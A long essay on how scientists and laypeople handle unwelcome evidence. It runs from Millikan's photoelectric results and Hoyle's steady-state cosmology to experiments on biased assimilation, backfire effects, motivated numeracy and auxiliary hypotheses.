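Robert Millikan accepted a result that he had measured himself and rejected the theory that had predicted it. Light can knock electrons out of a metal, and in 1905 Einstein proposed that it does so because it travels in separate packets, or quanta. Each packet has energy hν, where ν is the frequency of the light and h is Planck's constant. An electron that absorbs a packet uses up some energy, p, in escaping from the metal. The fastest electrons should therefore come out with energy

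E = hν − p

To measure E, an experimenter applies a reverse voltage V and raises it until even the fastest electrons turn back. At that point eV = hν − p, where e is the electron's charge. A graph of V against frequency should be a straight line with slope h/e for any metal.

Millikan spent about ten years testing Einstein's photoelectric equation. Tarnish on metal surfaces spoils the measurement, so he built a device that shaved sodium, potassium and lithium clean with a knife inside a vacuum. *A Direct Photoelectric Determination of Planck's "h"*, published in 1916, reports the straight lines that Einstein's equation predicted and a value for h of 6.57 × 10⁻²⁷ erg-seconds, within 1% of the modern figure. Yet in the same paper Millikan called the light quantum "reckless" and the theory behind the equation untenable. He thought that an electromagnetic disturbance could not stay concentrated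 in space. He also pointed to interference, in which two beams of light cancel to leave dark bands, as waves do. He added that he believed Einstein himself had given up the idea, but Einstein had not.

Millikan's core claim was that light spreads out as a wave. His caveat was that something other than light quanta might produce Einstein's equation. This caveat easily passes the prior-commitment test, because physicists had objected to the light quantum on these grounds since 1905. When Planck and three colleagues recommended Einstein to the Prussian Academy in 1913, they asked its members not to hold the light quantum against him.

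The caveat also had testable consequences. If light arrives as a spread-out wave, an atom can collect only the small part that falls on it, so an atom a metre from a one-watt lamp would need minutes to gather enough energy to release an electron. In 1928 Ernest Lawrence and Jesse Beams found that electrons came out within about three billionths of a second. A defender of waves could reply that some atoms had already stored most of the energy, and Millikan had considered such theories. It was harder to answer Arthur Compton, who showed in 1923 that X-rays bouncing off electrons lose the amount of energy expected when two particles collide. Millikan nevertheless said in his Nobel lecture of 1924 that localised light quanta were "far from being established". The next year, further experiments showed that energy and momentum balance in each individual collision, and most remaining resistance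 ended.

Millikan was wrong about light, but he was right that his straight-line results of 1916 did not require light quanta. In the late 1960s Willis Lamb and Marlan Scully derived the photoelectric equation by treating the atoms with quantum mechanics and the light as an ordinary wave. Millikan's mistake was to call the light-quantum theory untenable when his data left the question open.

Millikan told the story differently in his 1950 autobiography. He recalled thinking in 1915 that his results proved "simply and irrefutably" that light transfers its energy to electrons in whole quanta, and that they scarcely allowed any interpretation but Einstein's. The historian Roger Stuewer has pointed out how poorly this fits what Millikan wrote at the time. Only a year before the autobiography, in a tribute for Einstein's seventieth birthday, Millikan had recalled that the equation seemed unreasonable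 to him even as he confirmed it. He may have misremembered or tidied up the story. Someone who read only the autobiography would not know there had been a caveat, which is a good reason to date caveats from papers and letters rather than memoirs.

### Hoyle and the microwave background

Fred Hoyle proposed the steady-state theory with Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold in 1948. In this theory, the universe has no beginning and new matter slowly appears as space expands. That same year, Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman calculated that a universe with a hot beginning should now be full of faint radiation at about 5 degrees above absolute zero. In 1965, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported that their antenna in New Jersey picked up radiation at about 3.5 degrees from every part of the sky.

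Hoyle almost gave up the steady-state theory. In an article in *Nature* in October 1965, he wrote that it would probably have to be discarded, at least in its familiar form. But within a few years he was looking for another source for the cosmic microwave background. He accepted that the radiation existed but denied that it was left over from a hot beginning. He proposed that stars had produced the energy as ordinary light, and that dust had absorbed the light and re-emitted it as microwaves.

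A numerical agreement supported Hoyle and Geoffrey Burbidge. Space contains roughly 3 × 10⁻³¹ grams of ordinary matter per cubic centimetre, and about a quarter of it is helium. Turning a gram of hydrogen into helium releases about 6 × 10¹⁸ ergs. If stars made all the helium, they released 0.25 × 3 × 10⁻³¹ × 6 × 10¹⁸, or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ ergs per cubic centimetre. Once dust had evened it out, radiation with that much energy would have a temperature of 2.8 kelvin, and the measured temperature of the cosmic microwave background is 2.7. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because temperature depends on the fourth root of the energy, so doubling the amount of matter would raise the answer by just 19%. But Hoyle and Burbidge could fairly say that their opponents had to treat it as an accident.

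Suitable dust was hard to find. In 1968 Hoyle, Chandra Wickramasinghe and Vincent Reddish suggested grains of solid hydrogen, which critics said would evaporate. In 1970 Burbidge and Arthur Wolfe explored the idea of many faint microwave sources instead, but the microwave sky is so smooth that there would have to be at least as many sources as galaxies. By the 1990s Hoyle, Burbidge and Jayant Narlikar had settled on extremely thin iron needles, about a millimetre long, which would form in the gas thrown out by exploding stars. Such needles absorb microwaves strongly for their weight. The three also replaced the steady state with a "quasi-steady" universe that swells and shrinks over tens of billions of years, so that the dust could even out the starlight of earlier cycles when the universe was denser.

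The caveat was that starlight absorbed and re-emitted by dust might not look perfectly thermal, since stars and dust differ from place to place. In 1990 the COBE satellite found that the radiation's spectrum was thermal to within 1%, and later analysis limited any deviations to less than about 50 parts per million of the peak. The dust also had to be thick enough to even out the starlight but thin enough for astronomers to see distant radio galaxies through it. Hoyle's group answered both points by placing most of the absorption in the universe's last dense phase. This was possible, but nobody could observe that phase directly.

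Supporters of the big bang had meanwhile made a riskier prediction. In 1970 two groups calculated that sound waves in the hot early universe should have left patches of a characteristic size in the radiation. Balloon experiments clearly measured the strongest patches, about a degree across, in 2000. In 2003 Narlikar and colleagues fitted the pattern by attributing it to clusters of galaxies, using several adjustable quantities. Lakatos would have called their programme degenerating, because it was explaining measurements after its rival had predicted them.

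Hoyle also does poorly on the symmetry test. In 1950, reviewing a book by George Gamow, he argued that a hot beginning would have left space warmer than measurements of interstellar molecules allowed. When a later measurement of the temperature of space suited the big bang, he looked for another cause. The two positions are logically compatible, because radiation from stars could exist in either kind of universe. But he seems to have given little weight to a stellar source until he needed one.

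### Do theories die with their holders?

Hoyle died in 2001 without accepting the big bang, which most cosmologists had accepted long before. Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth generally prevails because its opponents die and a younger generation grows up familiar with it, not because its opponents are persuaded.

In a 1978 paper in *Science*, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's claim by asking whether younger scientists accepted the evolution of species sooner than older ones after *On the Origin of Species* was published. Later accounts of their findings conflict. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities, they tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence. Others report that those who rejected evolution were on average about ten years older than those who accepted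 it. These could be two descriptions of a weak effect. If three in four scientists accepted evolution, and ages within each group had a standard deviation of 13 years, a ten-year gap would account for only about a tenth of the variation in who accepted it. Hull and his colleagues attributed less than a tenth of the variation to age.

Geologists are a more direct counterexample to Planck's claim. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, which looks for a similar pattern in fiction, describes the evidence for the claim as mixed and cites a study in which older geologists were readier than younger ones to adopt plate tectonics. The paper suggests that the older geologists had more secure jobs and so could hold unorthodox views at less risk. If so, having a stake in a field can make people cautious about new theories, and tenure can remove that caution.

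Studies of everyday research give Planck more support. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, analysed the text of 20 million biomedical papers and found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on new ideas. Papers that paired a young first author with an experienced last author also tended to try newer ideas. Cheng and Weinberg (2024), in *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, likewise describe young biomedical researchers as more open to new ideas. Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, summarises a study which found that younger scientists more often replace established ideas, while older ones become better at linking work that nobody had connected. But a biologist who keeps using the methods she learned at thirty may do so because she is good at them, without having explained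 away any evidence against them.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied whether activity in a subfield changes after a leading scientist dies. They identified 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. They used an algorithm that groups papers by content to define 3,076 small subfields around these scientists' recent papers, then matched these with 31,142 subfields around similar papers by leading scientists who were still alive. If activity changed in the subfields of scientists who had died but not in the matched subfields, the death was probably the cause.

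After a death, papers in the subfield by the scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. These other scientists' output of papers in the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while their output in the least cited quarter did not clearly change. Most of them were outsiders rather than established rivals, since they had published little or nothing in the subfield before.

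Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the famous scientists had been blocking newcomers. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 scientists had sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and three had edited journals. The newcomers arrived mainly after the deaths of the most eminent scientists, which suggests that outsiders had been unwilling to challenge them. Fewer newcomers entered where the dead scientist's co-authors sat on grant panels, though comparisons of this kind can't establish cause.

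The study measured who published, not what anyone believed, though people often cite it as proof of Planck's claim. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics using more recent ideas from elsewhere, and mostly did not overturn what it had accepted. Even a leading scientist who was right about everything and responded promptly to new evidence could have deterred outsiders. The study is therefore good evidence that a dominant figure can slow the arrival of new work, but weak evidence that such people explain away contrary findings. Azoulay and colleagues note that direct tests have given little support to the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories.

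### Scientists watched at work

Scientists often raise caveats in conversation long before anyone publishes them. Trickett, Schunn and Trafton, in *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, filmed three scientists analysing their own data. Two astronomers discussed images of a ring-shaped galaxy for 53 minutes. A physicist, working alone, spent 15 minutes thinking aloud about the output of a computer model he had built. The researchers classed each feature the scientists noticed as expected or anomalous, and counted how often the scientists came back to it.

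The astronomers noticed 27 features, of which 9 were anomalous, and the physicist noticed 9, of which 4 were anomalous. All three gave the anomalies more attention:

| Average number of later mentions | Anomalous features | Expected features |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomers, same image | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Astronomers, later images | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| Physicist, same image | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Physicist, later images | 7.7 | 5.2 |

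At one point the astronomers could not explain why a large cloud of gas was forming no stars. They agreed that they couldn't ignore it, and one of them proposed to "gloss over it", but they came back to the cloud several times over the next 20 minutes. They suggested four more explanations and discussed whether it was worth collecting more data. The physicist said he was finished, but then began to worry about a growth pattern that he had apparently explained two images earlier.

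However, scientists who paid attention to contrary evidence did not always accept it. When the astronomers saw no hydrogen where they expected it, one wondered whether they had observed too narrow a range of velocities. When the physicist failed to find a peak he was sure should be there, he blamed the scale of the picture. Both replies were saving caveats. The physicist could test his at once by redrawing the image, and in one such case he kept adjusting the scale until the missing feature appeared. He was right that it was there, but Trickett and colleagues note that he distrusted the picture when it contradicted a strong expectation. He would have had no reason to change the scale if the feature had looked right.

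Three people can't show how scientists in general behave, and the statistical tests treat their remarks, rather than the people, as the sample. The counts also depend on how one divides up a conversation. *That's Odd! How Scientists Respond to Anomalous Data*, an earlier analysis of the same sessions by Trickett, Trafton and colleagues, divided the conversations differently and reported 3.0 mentions per anomaly for the physicist instead of 5.0, though the direction of the result was the same. None of the anomalies threatened a theory on which the scientists had built their reputations, and the physicist had not yet seen the laboratory results that his model was meant to match.

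### Who gets called stubborn

Trickett and colleagues open their study with a story that they say almost certainly never happened, in which Carl Linnaeus squashed a beetle that did not fit his classification and asked, "What beetle?" Stories like this survive because they are funny and because everyone knows how the science turned out. Historians' cases are better documented, but historians rarely write books about ordinary mistakes, such as an astronomer suspecting an unseen planet and then finding an error in his arithmetic.

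People also describe the same conduct differently once they know who was right. In 1906 Walter Kaufmann published measurements of fast electrons that disagreed with Einstein's special theory of relativity and fitted two rival theories better. Einstein conceded this the next year but kept his theory. He said that the rivals were improbable because they explained so little else, and that only a wider range of observations could show whether the measurements contained a hidden error. Alfred Bucherer's experiments of 1908 favoured Einstein, and physicists eventually concluded that Kaufmann's had not been accurate enough to decide the matter. People now tell this as a story about good judgment, but Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, calls Einstein's later resistance to quantum mechanics a crusade and uses it to introduce research on how ageing scientists become gatekeepers.

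If Bucherer had found what Kaufmann found, Einstein's 1907 reply might now appear in lists of excuses, next to Le Verrier's second planet. To judge whether such replies were reasonable, a historian would have to use only what was known at the time. Few historians have tried this on any scale. Some consciousness researchers have avoided hindsight by having both sides state their predictions before the experiment.

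## Laboratory experiments on how people weigh unwelcome evidence

Psychologists can avoid the problem of hindsight by writing the evidence themselves. They can give the same invented study to people who will welcome it and people who won't, and compare how the two groups judge it. Since the 1970s, such experiments have repeatedly shown that people are harder on evidence they dislike. Researchers still disagree about whether people do this because they want a particular answer, and about how much it stops them from changing their minds.

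### The death-penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper published the best-known of these experiments in 1979. Guess and Coppock (2020), political scientists who later repeated it, describe the procedure. The experimenters surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and chose 48 with strong and consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read a card that gave only the result of a study, and rated how far it had changed their views on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read how the researchers had done the study and what critics had said about it, and rated how well done and how convincing the study was. They wrote a short essay explaining their answers and rated their change of view again. Then they repeated these steps with a study that reached the opposite conclusion.

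The experimenters had made up both studies. One compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted it. Some students read that the comparison of neighbouring states showed a deterrent effect, and others read that it showed none, so the better method did not always support the same conclusion.

Supporters of the death penalty rated a study that found a deterrent effect 3.2 points more convincing than one that found against deterrence, while opponents rated the first study 2.2 points less convincing than the second. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. Opponents were unimpressed even by the study that supported their view, which they rated at 0.1, but they found the other study much less convincing.

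The students also reported how each study had changed their belief that the death penalty deters murder:

| What the student had just read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result only: it deters | +1.9 | +0.7 |
| Result only: it does not deter | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| Details and criticisms of the study finding deterrence | +0.7 | −1.0 |
| Details and criticisms of the study finding none | +0.7 | −0.8 |

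After seeing only a study's result, both supporters and opponents said that their views had moved towards it. After reading the details, supporters said that the study against deterrence had strengthened their belief in deterrence, and opponents said that the study in favour had strengthened their disbelief. The details included criticisms that they could use as saving caveats. In the version that Guess and Coppock reused, for example, critics complain that ten other pairs of states might have given a different result. The study's imaginary researchers reply that they tried ten other pairs and found much the same. A reader who still rejected the study because of its choice of states was relying on a caveat that had already failed an independent check.

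By the end, supporters reported that their belief in deterrence had risen by 1.4 points, and opponents reported that theirs had fallen by 1.8. Lord and his colleagues concluded that reading the same mixed evidence had moved the two groups' views further apart, an effect psychologists call attitude polarization.

### Did their views really move apart?

The students had estimated their own change of view, which people may do badly. A student who thinks a study is poor may say it made her more certain just to express that opinion. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies to see how general the result was. They found that people who judged the evidence one-sidedly also tended to report changing their views, and that reported views on capital punishment polarized. But Guess and Coppock say that no replication has found polarization when researchers compared people's views measured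 before and after the reading.

Other studies also suggest that polarization is uncommon. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao counted people as polarized only if they moved from a moderate view to an extreme one, not if they had been neutral and formed an opinion. They found that polarization was infrequent. In *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* (2010), 187 undergraduates read information on only one side of the death-penalty debate. Those who had opposed the punishment became less opposed, and those who had favoured it did not clearly change. However, people who give extreme answers often give milder ones when asked again, so a before-and-after comparison can't show that the reading caused the change.

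Lord's team could not isolate the effect of reading the two studies, because all 48 students read both and there was no comparison group that read something else. Guess and Coppock (2018) added comparison groups in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* They recruited people online with clear views on capital punishment, 287 supporters and 395 opponents according to the paper's *Errata*. Each person read two randomly chosen reports, which could find deterrence, find the opposite or be inconclusive.

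As in the 1979 experiment, 118 people read one report on each side, and they answered much as the Stanford students had. Supporters said their belief in deterrence had risen by 2.8 points, and opponents said theirs had fallen by 3.5. But both groups ended up about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale than people on their own side who had read two inconclusive reports, though among supporters the difference could easily be due to chance. If people had judged their own changes accurately, supporters should have ended up higher than that comparison group and opponents lower. People who read two reports in favour of deterrence finished about one point higher than people who read two against, among supporters and opponents alike.

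The participants called the unwelcome study weak and said it had moved them further from its conclusion, but on average their views still shifted slightly towards that conclusion. Both can be true, because people can discount a study and still be slightly persuaded by it. The ratings in the 1979 experiment are good evidence that people discount unwelcome studies, but poor evidence that they become more convinced of what they already thought.

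Support for the death penalty changed less than belief in deterrence. Replacing two unfavourable reports with two favourable ones raised support by 0.68 points among supporters and, after correction, by only 0.23 among opponents. An opponent who thinks executions are wrong even if they prevent murders has no reason to change their view further.

Guess and Coppock ran two other experiments. In one, 2,122 Americans read evidence about gun control within weeks of a mass shooting in Orlando. In the other, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information, and 11 were statistically significant. The gun evidence barely changed people's preferred policies, but supporters of stricter gun laws who read that such laws don't work became about seven percentage points less likely to support them. Guess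 and Coppock acknowledge that an average can hide a minority who moved the other way. Coppock (2016) had already concluded from 20 survey experiments that the effects of political persuasion are, as his title puts it, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*.

Political scientists had also worried that corrections might strengthen false beliefs, a result called the backfire effect. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published experiments in which people read mock news articles about Iraq, some of which included a correction saying that the country had no weapons of mass destruction. Conservatives who read the correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then ran 36 versions of the experiment on different topics and, as Guess and Coppock report, found a backfire in only one. However, Nyhan and colleagues twice found that correcting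 a myth about vaccines made the people most wary of vaccines less willing to have them.

In a 2020 review, Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer concluded that backfire effects were not robust, and that researchers had tended to find them when using less reliable measures. Nyhan, whose own reputation rested partly on the effect, gave up the strong version of the claim. He wrote in 2021 that backfire effects were rare and could not explain why false political beliefs last.

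In most of these experiments the researchers chose the topics, and perhaps the participants didn't care enough about them. *Confronting Core Issues* reports experiments in which people named the political issue that mattered most to them, then read arguments against their position written by the language model GPT-3. Their attitudes polarized only when the arguments were vitriolic. This is a limited exception, because abuse gives people a reason to resist an argument apart from the evidence in it.

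### Motivated scepticism

People in the death-penalty experiments may have cared about the answer, but it could not affect their health or income. In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave people a more personal stake. *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, a Decision Science News post about their paper, quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of the method. The experimenters said they were testing people for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a test strip and watched for it to turn green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so everyone saw the same result, but it was good news only for those who had been told that green meant they had the deficiency.

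People who received bad news took longer to decide that the test was finished and were more likely to test themselves again. They also rated the test as less accurate and mentioned more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected it. These last answers are saving caveats, since the people who gave them accepted that the strip stayed the same colour but denied that it showed a deficiency. Ditto and Lopez called this behaviour motivated scepticism. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) similarly found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker.

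Kunda (1990) had proposed an explanation that fits both sets of results. In her account, people who want to be accurate choose the beliefs and methods of reasoning that seem most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion choose those most likely to produce it. But she argued that the second group still needs a credible reason to reject unwelcome evidence, which explains why participants looked for something wrong with the test instead of just declaring themselves healthy.

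Kunda and Rasyid Sanitioso found signs of this limit in 1989, when they led students to believe that either extraversion or introversion helps people succeed academically. Students who heard that introversion helps then described themselves as less extraverted than students who heard the opposite. But most of them were fairly extraverted to begin with, and they still described themselves as more extraverted than introverted, because their memories limited how far they could move towards the flattering answer.

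The saliva test has a weakness, however. Most students are healthy and know it, so the bad news was also surprising. Suppose that 5% of students have the deficiency and that the strip is right 90% of the time. A student with a bad result then has only a 32% chance of having the deficiency, while a student with a good result has a more than 99% chance of being healthy. Even someone who didn't care about the answer would have good reason to repeat the test after a bad result and not after a good one.

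### The numeracy dispute

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, asked people what a small table of numbers showed. For some of them, the table described an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

About 75% of cream users improved, compared with 84% of people who didn't use it, so cream users were more likely to get worse. The experimenters had chosen the numbers so that either of two shortcuts would wrongly suggest that the cream worked. Far more cream users got better than got worse, and more people got better with the cream than without it.

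Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table comparing cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. The columns gave the number of cities where crime had fallen or risen. The experimenters could make either table support either conclusion by swapping its column headings. The journal version, Kahan (2017), reports a sample of 1,111 American adults, each of whom saw one of the four versions. They had also taken a test of numeracy, or skill at reasoning with numbers.

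The experiment tested two explanations of political disputes about facts. If people disagree because they understand science poorly, numerate people should divide less along party lines over the gun table. They should divide more if people use their abilities to protect beliefs that their political group shares. Under the second explanation, a numerate liberal who glances at the table and thinks that gun bans increase crime would dislike this, check the percentages and find that crime actually fell more often where there was a ban. If another table seemed at first glance to show that bans reduce crime, she would stop there and get the answer wrong. A less numerate liberal would be more likely to get the first table wrong, but about equally likely to get the second one wrong.

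The results fitted the second explanation. Highly numerate people did better on the skin-cream table, but they were the most divided on the gun table. They were about 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. For less numerate people, the gap was about 25 points.

Later researchers have found it hard to reproduce the increase with numeracy. Ballarini and Sloman reported failing to replicate it while testing a method of reducing bias. A guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. This objection protected the original finding and appeared on an interested party's website, but it was fair because the experiment had a different main purpose. The post also recommended a form that researchers can use to plan and register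 a replication before collecting data. If both sides accept the plan in advance, neither can easily blame the design afterwards.

Other researchers have since repeated the test. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) followed a plan registered in advance, while Connor, Sullivan and colleagues used new subjects and questions about migration policy in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. Clever people may therefore be no more prone to this error than others, though they can still make it.

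Even the original result can be explained without assuming that participants wanted a particular answer. If the numerate liberal has read ten studies that found gun bans reduce crime, and her first glance at the table suggests the opposite, she has good reason to suspect that she misread it, just as a shopper who expects to pay £30 has good reason to check a bill for £300. The task was to say what the table showed, not whether gun bans work, so her beliefs about gun bans should not have affected her final answer, but they could reasonably have affected whether she checked the table again.

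### Telling a wish from a prior belief

All these experiments are hard to interpret because a result that someone doesn't want is usually also one they didn't expect. By the Bayesian arguments about saving caveats, even a person with no stake should be more suspicious of an unexpected result than of an expected one. Polarization alone doesn't prove bias either, as Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*. If wishful and unbiased readers would give the same answers, researchers can't tell from the answers which kind of reader gave them. Economists call this an identification problem.

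Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand explained in 2020 why random assignment doesn't separate the effect of a result being unwelcome from the effect of its being unexpected. Kahan's team could randomly assign which table a Republican saw, but not what Republicans already believed about guns. Switching tables therefore changed both whether the result was welcome and whether it was expected. Researchers can measure beliefs beforehand and compare people who started with the same opinion, but a single question about gun bans doesn't capture things like which earlier studies people have read and how far they trust criminologists.

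Studying people whose wishes and expectations conflict would help researchers separate the effects of the two. For example, a campaigner for gun control may have concluded reluctantly, after reading the research, that gun bans don't reduce crime. If she doubts new evidence that they do, it isn't because she dislikes the conclusion. Ordinary surveys include few people like her.

The economist Michael Thaler tried to remove the effect of prior beliefs instead. In an experiment published in 2024, he asked about 1,000 Americans to estimate politically significant figures, such as the murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Each person gave a median estimate, one they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true figure was higher or lower than their estimate. The message came either from a source that always told the truth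 or from one that always said the opposite. Participants didn't know which source they had, and had to estimate the probability that it was the truthful one.

Suppose the message says "higher". For someone who has given an honest median,

P("higher" | truthful source) = P(figure is above the median) = 1/2

P("higher" | false source) = P(figure is below the median) = 1/2

Both sources are equally likely to send this message, and the same is true of "lower", so a person can't tell from either message which source sent it. The person's median already reflects their opinions about crime, however strong, so they should trust both messages equally. But a Republican may still prefer to hear that murders rose under Obama, and a Democrat may prefer to hear that they fell.

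Thaler found that people trusted messages favouring their own party more than messages favouring the other, on topics including immigration, crime, racial discrimination, climate change and gun laws. This result is better evidence of motivated reasoning than any of the older experiments, but it depends on people accurately stating their medians, the values they think the true answers are equally likely to be above or below. If a Republican really thought there was a 55% chance that the murder rate was higher than her stated median, she could reasonably give the message "higher" a 55% chance of being true and "lower" a 45% chance. Such errors could explain the whole result only if people on both sides stated medians less favourable to their party than their real opinions.

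Thaler also used the method on topics such as cancer survival and infant mortality, where nearly everyone hopes for good news. He found no tendency to trust good news more, and his estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect a third as large as the political one. Wanting something to be true apparently doesn't always bias people's judgment. Political questions may differ because the answers also affect how people see themselves and their side.

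In *Believe What You Will*, Jettinghoff (2025) argues that a strong prior can justify doubting a good study but shouldn't turn an anecdote into evidence. In four studies, people were more willing to count anecdotes or a single non-expert's opinion as evidence when these supported what they wanted to believe. This makes the Bayesian explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out, because someone who already believes a claim may reasonably think an anecdote in its favour is more likely to be true or typical.

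Another of Jettinghoff's findings is harder to explain by prior beliefs alone. He asked people whether they approved of letting social and emotional goals influence what they believe about facts. Those who approved showed a self-serving bias, and those who disapproved did not. Kunda and others had assumed that people must hide their bias from themselves to keep it, but some of Jettinghoff's participants saw nothing wrong with it. But when he gave people a moral reason to prefer one conclusion, even those who said they valued unbiased reasoning treated anecdotes as evidence.

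People can also correct some of this unevenness when someone points it out. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, asked some readers of the death-penalty studies to consider whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite. This symmetry test reduced biased assimilation more than telling readers to be fair did. If readers had rated the studies differently only because they had carefully weighed them against what they already knew, the question should have had little effect. At least part of the bias therefore seems to come from not thinking to ask the question, which can happen whether or not people want a particular answer.

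### Saving caveats from people with nothing at stake

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran an experiment, which they did not publish in full, about an imaginary student called Tom W. Participants read a psychologist's sketch that described Tom as intelligent, tidy and uncreative, with little sympathy for other people. They then learned that he was training to teach disabled children, and had to explain how this fit with the sketch. The sketch was based on tests of uncertain validity, so the easiest explanation was that it was wrong, but fewer than 20% of participants gave that explanation.

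In *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*, Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado (2024) repeated the experiment and added two stories, one about a social situation and one about physical events. They analysed answers from 119 people, who had no reason to care about Tom or anyone else in the stories.

| Story | Blamed the original report | Added an explanation that saved it | Could not fit the two together |
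|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's personality | 8% | 75% | 7% |
| Social | 42% | 47% | 12% |
| Physical | 60% | 35% | 5% |

Only 37% of all responses blamed the report, an answer the researchers counted as updating the original belief. Another 52% kept the report and added an auxiliary assumption to explain the conflict. For example, one person suggested that Tom had had a difficult childhood and wanted to help other children. The paper's discussion gives the share who doubted the report across all three stories as less than 20%, which matches Kahneman and Tversky's result but not the paper's new results.

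The wording of the task probably encouraged these inventions. The experimenters asked people to outline a theory connecting the report with what happened, and "the report was wrong" doesn't sound much like one. Someone who wrote about Tom's childhood may also have trusted the sketch much less without saying so. The 37% figure therefore measures how many people mentioned a fault in the report, not how many changed their minds about it.

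Papakonstantinou and colleagues then gave 29 other people pairs of conflicting reports and varied how credible each source was. In one pair, an anonymous blog accused a politician of involvement in corruption, and a respected news outlet refuted the charge in detail. Participants could have just believed the more credible source, but in 27% of cases they added an auxiliary assumption. The proportion was highest, at 38%, when a weak source came first and a strong one contradicted it. With so few participants, this difference could be due to chance, and credibility may have mattered more than the experiment could detect.

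The responses of Chinn and Brewer's students had already suggested that a saving caveat is weak evidence of a motive, and these results allow a rough estimate of how weak. If people who want to keep a belief always offer a caveat, and people who don't care do so 52% of the time, as in the three stories, then hearing one multiplies the odds that the speaker was protecting a belief by 1/0.52, or about 1.9. That would raise a 50% chance to 66%, or to only 57% using the figure for Tom W., where 75% of people offered a caveat. The figures for other subjects are unknown, and caveats may be rarer when nobody asks for an explanation, which would make each one stronger evidence of a motive.

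Trying to explain an awkward result does not always lead people to protect their beliefs. In *Explaining increases belief revision in the face of (many) anomalies*, Williams, Walker and Lombrozo asked 275 adults to work out how a university ranked students from different courses. The university used how far each student's mark was above the course average, relative to the spread of marks on that course, whereas most people expect the student with the higher mark to rank higher. A student with 69% in a course where nearly everyone scored close to 65% could therefore outrank one with 85% in a course where marks ranged widely around 79%.

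Participants studied five ranked pairs for 90 seconds each. Some saw only one pair that conflicted with the intuitive rules, and others saw four. Half of the participants had to explain each ranking, and the rest could write down whatever they were thinking. When four pairs conflicted, participants who explained the rankings learned more of the correct rule than those who wrote freely. When only one pair conflicted, explaining made no clear difference. Among those who wrote freely, seeing four conflicting pairs did not clearly improve learning compared with seeing one. A single odd ranking is easy to dismiss as a clerical error, but people who have to explain four may find it simpler to give up the intuitive rules.

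## Political and religious believers who accept the facts and change what they mean

When American troops found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, most supporters and opponents of the war accepted that none had turned up. Some supporters said Saddam Hussein must have moved or hidden them before the invasion. Political and religious believers often accept unwelcome facts but reinterpret them like this, though surveys and field reports can exaggerate how firmly they hold the beliefs they seem to be protecting.

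### Same facts, different conclusions

Gaines, Kuklinski and colleagues (2007), in *Same facts, different interpretations*, repeatedly surveyed the same people, mainly University of Illinois students, during the Iraq War. They asked participants what they believed about American deaths and Iraqi weapons, how they interpreted these facts, and how well they thought the government was handling the war. Most held similar and fairly accurate beliefs about the facts. But Republicans tended to see the number of deaths as small, while Democrats tended to see it as large, and these interpretations drove their opinions of the war. Better-informed people were more effective at finding interpretations that supported their side.

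Whether a thousand deaths is a large number depends on the comparison. To find out whether people had changed their standard to suit their party, a researcher would have to ask them before the war how many deaths would be too many. The claim that Saddam moved the weapons, by contrast, is either true or false. Gaines and colleagues treated it as an interpretation, but Nyhan and Reifler, who ran the experiments on corrections about Iraq, counted it as a false belief because the evidence in the American inspectors' report contradicted it. How often partisans seem to accept the facts therefore depends partly on how researchers classify such claims.

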